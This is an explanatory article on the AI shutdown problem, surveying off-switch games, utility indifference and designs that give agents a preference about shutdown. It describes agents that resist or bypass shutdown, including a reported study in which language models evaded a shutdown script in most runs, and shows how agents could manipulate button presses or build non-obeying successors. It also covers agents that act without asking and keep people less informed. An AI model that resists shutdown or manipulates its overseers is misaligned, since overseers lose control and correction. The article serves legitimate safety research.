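# AI designs that combine uncertainty about goals with a built-in preference about shutdown

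## Why would anyone give an AI a preference about being shut down?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that works competently at a task and also lets people turn it off. AI safety researchers have studied it since the mid-2010s, mostly with small mathematical models in which an agent, a person and an off switch interact. Some researchers make the agent unsure what people want, so that it learns something useful from a person's decision to switch it off. Others give the agent a value for shutdown itself. Designers turn to this built-in value when uncertainty doesn't give the agent enough reason to accept shutdown, and some use both.

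In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A utility function expresses that goal in numbers. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, define it as assigning a real number to every outcome, with larger numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Most actions can lead to more than one outcome, so the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. This sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected-utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

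### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose a robot has the goal of fetching coffee, with utility 1 for a delivered cup and 0 for anything else. If there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody switches it off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9. Disabling the switch first has an expected utility of 1, so a robot that maximises expected utility disables it. The robot's utility function puts no value on being on, but the robot has to stay on to deliver the coffee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat in *The Off-Switch Game* when they set out the problem.

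The same reasoning applies if the goal is to cure cancer or compute the digits of pi instead of fetching the coffee. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that an agent with almost any utility function can achieve higher values by continuing to operate, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. This pattern is usually called instrumental convergence, meaning that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. It remains the standard starting point, and *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes how to build shutdown tests from existing agent tasks, gives it as the reason to expect the problem to be hard. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that Russell applies the claim only to "more or less" any definite objective. The obvious exception is a goal of being off, which some of the designs below use.

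Two theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) make the informal argument more precise. He considered an agent that can prevent the press of a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it. He assumed, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences and cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. A designer who tries to stop an agent from resisting shutdown by making shutdown attractive may therefore get an agent that causes its own shutdown.

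Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) asked what an agent would do in situations its training never covered. They assumed that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function consistent with good behaviour in training. They showed that if the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards, then for any reward function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others, just as likely, that favour staying on.

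Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics of both results but disputes what people infer from them. He points out that an agent may have several goals, and respect for human preferences could be one of them. Showing that staying on serves one goal does not show that it serves the whole set, so the argument needs premises about what the other goals are and how much they weigh. He also finds the equal-likelihood assumption implausible, because current systems do generalize from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones (his example is a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes and will probably leave an albino snake alone too). He is criticizing the use of the shutdown problem in arguments about human extinction, where the missing premises matter a great deal. They matter less to a designer, because if an agent lets people switch it off only when its goals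 include respect for their wishes, someone still has to make sure its goals include that respect.

Experiments on language models give the worry some limited support. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the script and continued to further problems in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, that shutdown takes priority over every other instruction, cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. Thorstad adds that researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why somebody wanted the shutdown. This is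 one study of one task, and no model in it was doing anything harmful. Still, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, see the same logic in it as in the coffee robot example: if evading a shutdown instruction yields more utility than obeying it, the standard theory of rational choice requires the evasion.

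### Accepting shutdown as a means and valuing it for its own sake

An agent might let a person switch it off for either of two different reasons. Similarly, when a passenger shouts "stop", one driver might brake because the passenger may have seen a cyclist, while another might brake because he has promised to stop whenever a passenger tells him to, whatever he thinks of the reason. The two drivers usually behave the same way, but if they are sure the road is clear, only the second will brake.

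The first driver's reason corresponds to instrumental acceptance of shutdown. The agent has some other goal, typically to do what is good for the person, and treats the shutdown command as evidence about how to achieve it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the press of the switch as evidence that continuing was bad "by the agent's own lights". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person's decision to stop the machine with a bolt of lightning that also stops it, since only the person's decision is evidence about whether the machine was doing good. Thorstad makes a similar point with his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. An artificial agent that hears an urgent request to stop should likewise raise its estimate of the chance that continuing leads to disaster, and many agents that would otherwise resist shutdown would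 then prefer it.

The second driver is terminal acceptance, in which the agent values being off, or obeying the command, for its own sake. A built-in preference about shutdown is a preference of this kind. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) make the same distinction between final goals and sub-goals. They contrast their own design, in which shutdown is the final goal, with Russell's proposal for agents that aim to achieve human goals and begin uncertain about what those are.

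Wängberg and colleagues list four routes to an agent that accepts shutdown. Two of them fit this division, since uncertainty about the goal produces instrumental acceptance and a preference for being off produces terminal acceptance. The other two are meant to leave the agent with no reason to care about shutdown. Ignorance means designing the agent so that it cannot learn that shutdown is possible. Utility indifference means giving the agent exactly as much utility as it would lose by being shut down, so that it has no preference either way.

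The two kinds of acceptance can fail for different reasons. Instrumental acceptance depends on the agent's beliefs about its own goal and the person's judgement. Terminal acceptance can survive errors in those beliefs, but it depends on how much weight the agent gives shutdown relative to everything else it values. Soares and colleagues distrusted the simplest version of terminal acceptance, in which the designer adds penalties for deception and for blocking the off switch to a utility function that otherwise favours staying on. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The agent would still search for ways to keep people from the switch that the penalties don't cover.

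### What the agent has to do

To judge such designs one needs a statement of what counts as success. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have a first attempt at a task utility, possibly flawed, and a separate utility function that rewards shutting down. The job is to combine them into one function for the agent to maximise. They ask five things of the combination, which in plain terms are these:

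1. The agent shuts down when a person gives the shutdown command.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the command.
3. It has no incentive to cause the command, by pressing its own button or by getting somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise it does the task.

An agent that meets the first four conditions is corrigible, which here means that it accepts shutdown and correction without resisting them, provoking them or building successors that resist. The fifth condition rules out the trivial solution of a machine that does nothing.

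The third requirement forbids an agent from causing the shutdown command. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent that wants to be off but cannot reach its own button might do something deliberately harmful so that its programmers press the button. Thornley keeps this requirement in his formulation. Thorstad drops it because he thinks an agent should be free to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The disagreement matters for designs that make shutdown a goal, because they give the agent the incentive that the third requirement forbids and must make it harmless by other means.

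The requirement about successors is needed because switching off an agent may not stop the systems it has built. For example, an agent running a building site might write control software for the heavy machinery that ignores the shutdown command. The agent could then switch itself off on request while the cranes kept moving. Making the software obey takes time and effort, and Soares and colleagues admit that they do not know how much of the task an agent should give up for it. In 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all five requirements.

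Their list concerns incentives and does not mention the person's welfare. Carey and Everitt (2023) start from welfare in *Human Control*. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot first shapes the conversation, then the user decides whether to ask it to stop, and the chatbot either stops or does something else, such as opening a new chat window. Carey and Everitt name three conditions on this sequence.

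Obedience means that if the user requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1, along with any subagents it has created. Vigilance means that the user requests shutdown whenever, given the information she has, she can expect to be worse off if the agent continues than if it stops. She may also request it at other times. The agent must keep her vigilant, so it must not lie to her or withhold what she needs to know to decide. Caution means that shutdown itself does no harm in expectation, so the user's expected utility under shutdown is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level.

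The guarantee follows in two steps. In any situation where continuing would leave the person worse off than shutdown, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In any situation where she does not ask, continuing is at least as good for her as stopping. Averaged over all situations, then, she is no worse off than if the agent had simply shut down when the decision came:

E[U] ≥ E[U under shutdown]

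Obedience and vigilance are enough to guarantee this much, but the guarantee is worth little if shutdown has become a disaster. An agent that has made itself the only thing keeping the electricity on can obey every command and still avoid shutdown, because a vigilant person will not give the command. Caution prevents this by making the right-hand side at least 0, so the three conditions together guarantee that the person's expected utility is never below neutral.

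These conditions are more useful for testing a design than for building one. Vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the person, and Carey and Everitt concede that a designer who could write that down would have little need for an off switch. The conditions also allow some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while talking its user into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant user would still have no reason to stop it.

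### The off-switch game

The best-known argument that an agent can accept shutdown without a built-in preference for it comes from the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In this game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot still aims to maximise U, so it works for her benefit without knowing exactly what that is.

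The AI moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, which is called deference. The person then either lets it proceed, yielding U, or switches it off, yielding 0.

Take a perfectly rational person, who allows the action when U is positive or zero and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting then yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, or in one expression max(U, 0), the larger of the two numbers. Before the robot knows which case it is in, the three options have these expected values:

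- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

The value of max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. The same holds on average, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

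| Option | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Waiting beats the next best option by 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this margin the robot's incentive to let a person switch it off. They show that if the person is rational, the margin equals the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected loss from the bad cases (0.4 × 10 = 4). Waiting avoids the loss of 4 that comes with acting at once and keeps the gain of 6 that the robot would give up by switching off. The margin is the smaller figure because the robot would otherwise choose the better of those two alternatives.

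The robot's incentive to wait depends on the person's judgment. In many decision problems, uncertainty about the goal makes no difference, because an agent can replace the distribution with its average and behave just as before. A robot that did so in the example would value the plan at 2 and carry it out. Averaging fails in the off-switch game because the robot can still learn from the person's answer whether the plan is good or bad. If she were replaced with a coin that permitted the action half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is less than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value to a rational decision-maker. The comparison is exact, since the robot learns the sign of U from her decision.

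The result meets three of the five requirements, because the robot has no reason to disable the switch, has no reason to turn itself off, and still carries out good plans. The robot also stops when the person presses the switch, but only because the rules of the game give it no further move once it has chosen to wait. The game doesn't include successors, so it doesn't address the remaining requirement.

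The protection also depends on its assumptions being true. The robot loses its incentive to wait if it is wrongly confident about U or distrusts the person's judgement. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points to a more basic assumption, that the agent is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. Conitzer worries that people may be unable to tell whether an advanced system is dangerous, and that even when they can, they may be enjoying its benefits too much to switch it off.

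### Four ways to build the preference in

A built-in preference is meant to keep working when the uncertainty argument fails because of the agent's beliefs or the people who hold the switch. The simplest design adds a fixed reward for being off to the agent's other utilities, in the hope that a large enough reward will outweigh whatever the agent expects to gain by staying on. Goldstein and Robinson make shutdown the agent's only final goal but block it with obstacles, which people remove in return for useful work. Conitzer makes shutdown the agent's first goal and useful work its second, so the agent works for people as long as it cannot reach the switch. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown command lexical priority over all tasks, which means that any gain on the higher goal outweighs every possible gain on a lower one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives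 one reason to rank goals instead of adding them into a single reward. It proves that no single reward signal, summed over time with later rewards counting for less, can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a class of problems in which the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its own reward.

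## When does uncertainty about the goal stop protecting the off switch?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an uncertain robot never loses by waiting for a person who makes no mistakes. They also worked out what happens if she does make them. Acting at once and waiting lead to different results only when she would have pressed the switch, so those are the only cases that matter to the comparison. If she presses it at least sometimes, waiting beats acting at once exactly when the plan is bad on average in those cases:

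E[U | she would press the switch] < 0

Waiting must also be better than the robot switching itself off. This requires the plan to be good on average in the cases where the human would allow it.

Suppose the robot gives probability 0.6 to U = +10 and 0.4 to U = −10, and the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever value is true. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, while acting at once is worth 2, so the robot waits as long as e is below 0.4. If it were 95% sure that the plan was good, it would wait only if e were below 0.05. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers to the person only if it expects her to be wrong less often than it would be. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, even if the person is infallible, and any chance that she makes a mistake makes waiting worse than following its own judgement.

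Sometimes the off switch should not be protected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The usual model of this has a parameter β, which is 0 for a perfectly rational person and grows as her choices approach coin tosses. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a simple threshold for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It waits if and only if

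|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the robot stops waiting once it expects the plan to be worth more than 0.5. Doubling σ alone raises this limit to 2, and doubling β alone lowers it to 0.25. Wängberg and colleagues covered arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Why wanting to learn is not enough

A very small error rate in a person's answers can remove an AI's incentive to ask before acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an artificial assistant called Rob that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure she would want the room. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer always reflects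 what she wants. If her answer misleads with probability e, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%.

Alice's answer could mislead Rob because he mishears it, she is lying, or she is deceiving herself about what she wants. Training an agent to ignore these possibilities would give it a poor model of people, which would make it worse at many tasks. Lowering the error rate doesn't restore the guarantee, because for any rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident.

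Even a minor inconvenience could remove this margin. If interrupting Alice lowers her reward by more than 0.5, Rob should book without asking, even if she never errs. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies three assumptions behind the original result: the person is rational, giving feedback has no downside for her, and the game is played only once. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward and has to learn from her behaviour what that reward is.

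Neth also finds a gap in the comparison between waiting and free information. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about free information concerns an agent that hears the evidence and then chooses freely, whereas an agent that defers has to do what the person decides. This makes no difference if the person is always right. With an error rate of 2%, hearing Alice's answer and then choosing is worth 40 to Rob, since Rob would book whatever she said. Committing to follow her answer is worth slightly less than 40, so Rob has a reason not to let her decide, though it has no reason to avoid hearing from her.

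Some agents don't value the information. Good assumed an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. So may an agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Designers might want either kind of caution in a powerful system. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that knows it might update wrongly can sometimes expect to do better without the evidence.

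These last objections show only that an agent could refuse to learn, and Neth doesn't estimate how often one would. Misleading answers are a more practical worry because people often give them. Neth also says that a single refusal to defer could cause a catastrophe if the agent is about to do something irreversible. His example, borrowed from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An agent confident enough in the plan, and slightly doubtful about people's answers, would carry it out without asking.

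### A sign error in the reward

Rob's beliefs about Alice could be reasonable, in which case booking without asking is better for her on average. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) instead examines a robot whose designers made a mistake. In its main scenario, the person's preferences depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She knows θ, but the robot does not. The robot can choose a safe option worth 1 to her or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

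There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot calculates the risky option as 2 + 52θ. The robot has the correct probabilities for θ but doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong. If the error is there, events go as follows:

1. The person recommends the safe option. The robot compares its value of 1 with a risky option that it values at either 2 or 54, and takes the risky one.
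2. Before the risky option has done any harm, she tells the robot to shut down. The robot treats the command as evidence about θ, but it values shutdown at 0 and continuing at 2 or 54. No belief about θ could make shutdown look better, so it continues.
3. If θ is 1, she loses 50.

The loss occurs in 5% of all cases (0.1 × 0.5) and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever she tells the robot to do, and adding a shutdown command to the game has not helped her.

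The robot remains uncertain and is willing to learn from the person, but it is uncertain only about θ, and the mistake is in the formula. The earlier theorems don't apply because they assume that the robot ends up with correct beliefs after it sees what she does. Carey says that a mistaken prior (the probabilities the robot starts with) would cause the same problem.

The person does better if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command whatever it believes. She can then recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. She gets 1 if the robot works and follows her recommendation, and 0 if it is faulty, ignores her and has to be shut down, so she gets 0.9 on average.

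### A small part that engineers can check

Carey argues that people need the switch most when other parts of the system have failed, so it shouldn't depend on those parts all being right. He wants obedience to rest on a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify rigorously. The module must be able to override the robot's actions. The robot must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have some small incentive to keep it, even if the robot's reward function, prior or list of possible actions is wrong.

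Hard-coded obedience adds a module that can override the robot, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to leave that module alone. In a variant of the scenario, the robot can bypass the only stage where the person can shut it down. A faulty robot would have to obey there, so it skips that stage, and the person's average result is negative again.

One of the simple repairs Carey tries is to have the programmers give the robot a large reward for shutting down. The faulty robot then accepts shutdown, but a working robot also shuts down for the reward instead of doing anything useful, so the person gets 0.

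The programmers could instead use utility indifference, so that a robot that shuts down receives the utility it would have expected from continuing from that stage. The robot then stays where the person can stop it if the detour is slightly worse for it than the direct route, but takes the detour for even a slight gain, perhaps from reusing the parts of the shutdown button. The programmers could also match the shutdown utility to what the robot would get by avoiding shutdown altogether, but an indifferent robot often has no preferred action. A rule that it should follow the person whenever it is indifferent would make it follow her at every stage where it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem open, although he thinks it quite feasible to describe a suitable system within the CIRL framework.

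Another way to protect people is to have the robot check its own model for errors. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot follow a person's instructions for a trial period while it tests how well it can predict them. If it predicts badly, it defers to the person permanently. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell two actions apart. The person always picks the better one, the robot records a perfect prediction each time, and after the trial it always performs the worse one. If the better action were shutdown, the robot would pass the test and ignore shutdown commands from then on.

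### When the agent has finished learning

An agent can also lose its reason to wait by learning. Suppose the robot from the start of the section watches the person for years, until it gives probability 0.99 to the plan being worth +10 and 0.01 to −10. Waiting for her decision now gains the robot only 0.1 if she is infallible, and nothing if she errs 1% of the time. Once the robot thinks it can predict her answer, it no longer expects to learn anything from it. If she still objects, the robot may already have an explanation, such as a bias that keeps her from admitting what she wants.

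Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's reply to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours making AI systems uncertain about human preferences.

If the agent has learned the person's preferences correctly, losing its incentive to allow shutdown does no harm, since it will do what she wants anyway. The danger arises when the possibilities it started with don't include her true preferences, because more evidence can then only make it confident in a wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that decides to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure what that colour is and has good reason to find out, but it won't learn from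 studying colours that people don't want the paperclips.

The problem can appear before the agent has finished learning. In the original game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, waiting is worth 4 if the person errs 20% of the time. If the robot could instead disable the switch and then learn the plan's true value from a perfectly reliable source, its expected value would be 6. The better source is attractive because the robot is still very uncertain.

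A designer also cannot solve this by making the agent's uncertainty permanent. If nothing people do could give the agent information about its goal, a shutdown command would give it none. The agent would average over the possible goals and act on the result, as it would if a coin flip controlled the switch.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

Even an agent with the right goal and accurate beliefs may have a reason to bypass the switch if it and the person have different information. Carey and Everitt give conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever it is certain that a vigilant person would ask it to. One condition is that the agent knows what the person has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which each side sees only part of the situation. In these cases, the person is perfectly rational,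 asking carries no penalty, and both sides receive the same payoff.

In their File Deletion Game, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which is equally likely to suit only the old version or only the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

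| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks first. A person on version 1.0 doesn't know which code she would get. The average of +3 and −5 is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she accepts. Both versions are equally likely, so always asking is worth 1 on average.

The pair does better if the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, which the person still refuses on version 1.0 and accepts on version 2.0. The four equally likely results are now +3 and −1 for old code, and 0 and +5 for new code, with an average of 7/4. No pair of strategies can do better, and this one requires the assistant to bypass the switch half the time. The person would choose this arrangement if she were setting up the assistant in advance, but under it she can't stop old code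 from running on version 2.0, where it does slight harm.

Garber and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant can always defer if its observations add nothing to what the person already knows. If the person's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, it never needs to ask. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In one variant, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit, the best assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full version number, the best average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant can reach it only by running one of the two types of code without asking.

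Letting the assistant send messages can have the same effect. If it can pass on everything it has seen, it can always defer. But when the set of messages is limited, adding a single one can turn an assistant that always defers into one that hardly ever does. This happens because new information lets the two sides run the code in a better combination of situations, which they can sometimes reach only if the assistant acts alone. Even when the person draws no conclusions from the assistant's decision to ask, giving her more information can make it ask less. In that case the extra information can also reduce the payoff they share, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

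### When several agents share a switch

The off-switch game has one robot, but a company may have several AI agents working under one manager. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether agents that would each defer on their own still defer as a group. They find that any number of such agents will, if the value of their actions together is exactly the sum of the actions' separate values. Small departures from that rule can stop the group from deferring.

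In the example, two agents are each in charge of one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the firm gets the average of their separate values, weighted by budget share. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The manager knows the true values but sometimes errs, with β = 1. If the second campaign stays off, the first agent values asking the manager at 0.49 and launching at once at 0.48, so it prefers to ask.

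If the second agent launches without asking, the first agent's best choice changes to launching. It expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from asking, because the manager might let only the other campaign run, which the first agent thinks is the worst outcome. Likewise, the second agent expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking. Both therefore launch. This is the only pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of definite choices in which neither agent would gain by changing only its own. The agents in this model choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Agrawal and colleagues think communication or taking turns could make the problem either better or worse.

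### Calibrated uncertainty as a design target

Some researchers see an agent's refusal to obey a mistaken person as a benefit of the approach. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether treating shutdown as evidence is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug, as Carey argued. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty as accurately as they can, because too little uncertainty will make it hard to correct and too much will make it ineffective.

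They support this with a model in which a designer builds a robot for customers she hasn't met. The robot gets a noisy indication of what its customer wants. It is most valuable when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Making it less certain than that strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers its value to the customer, and the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

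This is a good answer to cases like the toddler in the car, where a well-calibrated agent serves the person better by refusing to defer. But it gives designers no way to check that an agent is well calibrated, or to stop one that isn't. Carey's faulty robot had exactly the right probabilities for θ, so testing those probabilities would not have revealed the fault. Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly. Once people's answers can mislead the agent, whether it defers depends on its prior over those preferences, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

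*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since an agent that nearly always defers might still avoid the most catastrophic outcomes. This is a weaker goal than proving that the switch will always work, but Neth doubts that such a proof can cover real agents. Strong assumptions about an agent's reasoning and its access to human preferences make a guarantee possible, but real agents may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions fit more agents but guarantee much less. Calibration doesn't ensure deference either. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant has accurate probabilities and the same payoffs as the person, yet it still does best by running the old code without asking.

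## Can a fixed reward for being off fill the gap?

A robot that is too sure of its plan, or too doubtful of the person's judgement, has no reason to wait for her decision. The simplest built-in preference gives it one by adding a fixed reward b to its utility whenever it is off, whether the person pressed the switch or the robot turned itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not include such a reward in the off-switch game, but the reward's effect follows from their published payoffs by simple algebra.

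### Which rewards make the robot wait

Let p be the probability, in the robot's view, that the person presses the switch if it waits, and assume that p is neither 0 nor 1. Write E[U | press] for the plan's expected value in the cases where she would press, and E[U | no press] for its expected value in the cases where she would let it proceed. The three options are then worth:

- acting at once: p × E[U | press] + (1 − p) × E[U | no press]
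- switching itself off: b
- waiting: p × b + (1 − p) × E[U | no press]

Waiting and acting lead to different results only if she presses. Waiting and self-shutdown lead to different results only if she doesn't. Subtracting one line from another gives:

waiting − acting = p × (b − E[U | press])

waiting − switching off = (1 − p) × (E[U | no press] − b)

Waiting therefore beats acting when b is above E[U | press], and it beats self-shutdown when b is below E[U | no press]. It is the best of the three options exactly when

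E[U | press] < b < E[U | no press]

In the original game, b = 0. A perfectly rational person presses only when U is negative, so 0 falls inside the range as long as the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The reward is meant for a robot that expects even the plans the person stops to be good, which puts its entire range above 0.

No reward works unless the lower limit is below the upper one, so the robot must believe that the plans she stops are worse on average than the plans she allows. She can make many mistakes as long as this condition holds. If she presses equally often whatever the plan is worth, the two limits are equal. If she is more likely to stop the better plans, no value of b makes waiting the best option.

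Suppose the robot believes that U is 10 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. It expects the person to press with probability 0.1 if U is 10 and 0.8 if U is 4. Its overall probability of a press is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and the limits are:

E[U | press] = (0.09 × 10 + 0.08 × 4) / 0.17 ≈ 7.2

E[U | no press] = (0.81 × 10 + 0.02 × 4) / 0.83 ≈ 9.9

| Reward b | Act at once | Wait | Switch itself off | Robot's choice |
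|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.40 | 8.18 | 0 | Bypasses the person |
| 5 | 9.40 | 9.03 | 5 | Bypasses the person |
| 8 | 9.40 | 9.54 | 8 | Waits |
| 10 | 9.40 | 9.88 | 10 | Switches itself off |

This robot thinks the plan is good for the person whatever happens, so it regards every press as a mistake. Its uncertainty alone doesn't stop it from bypassing her when there is no reward, but a reward of 8 makes it wait. The uncertainty still matters, because the range exists only if the robot thinks it can learn something from her choice.

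The range of workable rewards also depends on how much the plan is worth. If the plan were worth 20 or 8 instead, with the same probabilities, the range would be about 14.4 to 19.7. If it were worth 5 or 2, the range would be about 3.6 to 4.9. A robot with b = 8 would bypass the person in the first case and switch itself off in the second. This is why Carey's large reward for shutting down stopped both the faulty robot and the working one, since the faulty robot could expect far more from continuing.

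### When the range shrinks to a point

If the robot is certain that U is 10, it learns nothing about U from the person's choice. Both limits are then 10, so the only candidate left is b = 10. The robot bypasses her if the reward is any smaller and switches itself off if it is any larger. At exactly 10, all three options are worth the same to the robot, so it has no reason to interfere with the switch or to protect it.

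Utility indifference is meant to address this point. The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The threat alone wouldn't make the AI behave, since it could try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

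Soares and colleagues model the idea in three steps. The agent takes an action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a final action. Its normal (task) utility function, U_N, applies if the programmers have not pressed the button, and its shutdown utility function, U_S, applies if they have. In the simplest version, U_S assigns a fixed high value to shutting down and a lower value to doing anything else.

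The high amount resembles b, except that the agent receives it only after a press. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss on its task to make a press less likely if the amount is too low, or more likely if it is too high. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the chance that the programmers press the button is 0.5. The agent can give up 1 unit of task value to lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. It will lower the chance if the amount is below 7.75 and raise it if the amount is above 10.25.

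If the reward is between those two figures, the agent leaves the button alone, even though it is certain about the task's value. This range exists because the agent has to give up some value to manipulate people, and it narrows as that loss shrinks. If the agent had to give up only 0.1 units, it would leave the button alone only for rewards between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues say that the reward must therefore be closer to the task's value when the agent loses less by manipulating people. A more capable agent would probably find ways to manipulate people at a smaller loss.

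### A payment that adjusts itself

A fixed reward also stops being the right size when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more by staying on, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. An agent whose prospects collapse has a reason to get somebody to press the button, because the reward is now worth more than staying on. The designer usually cannot calculate the right reward in advance, because it depends on what the agent will be able to do.

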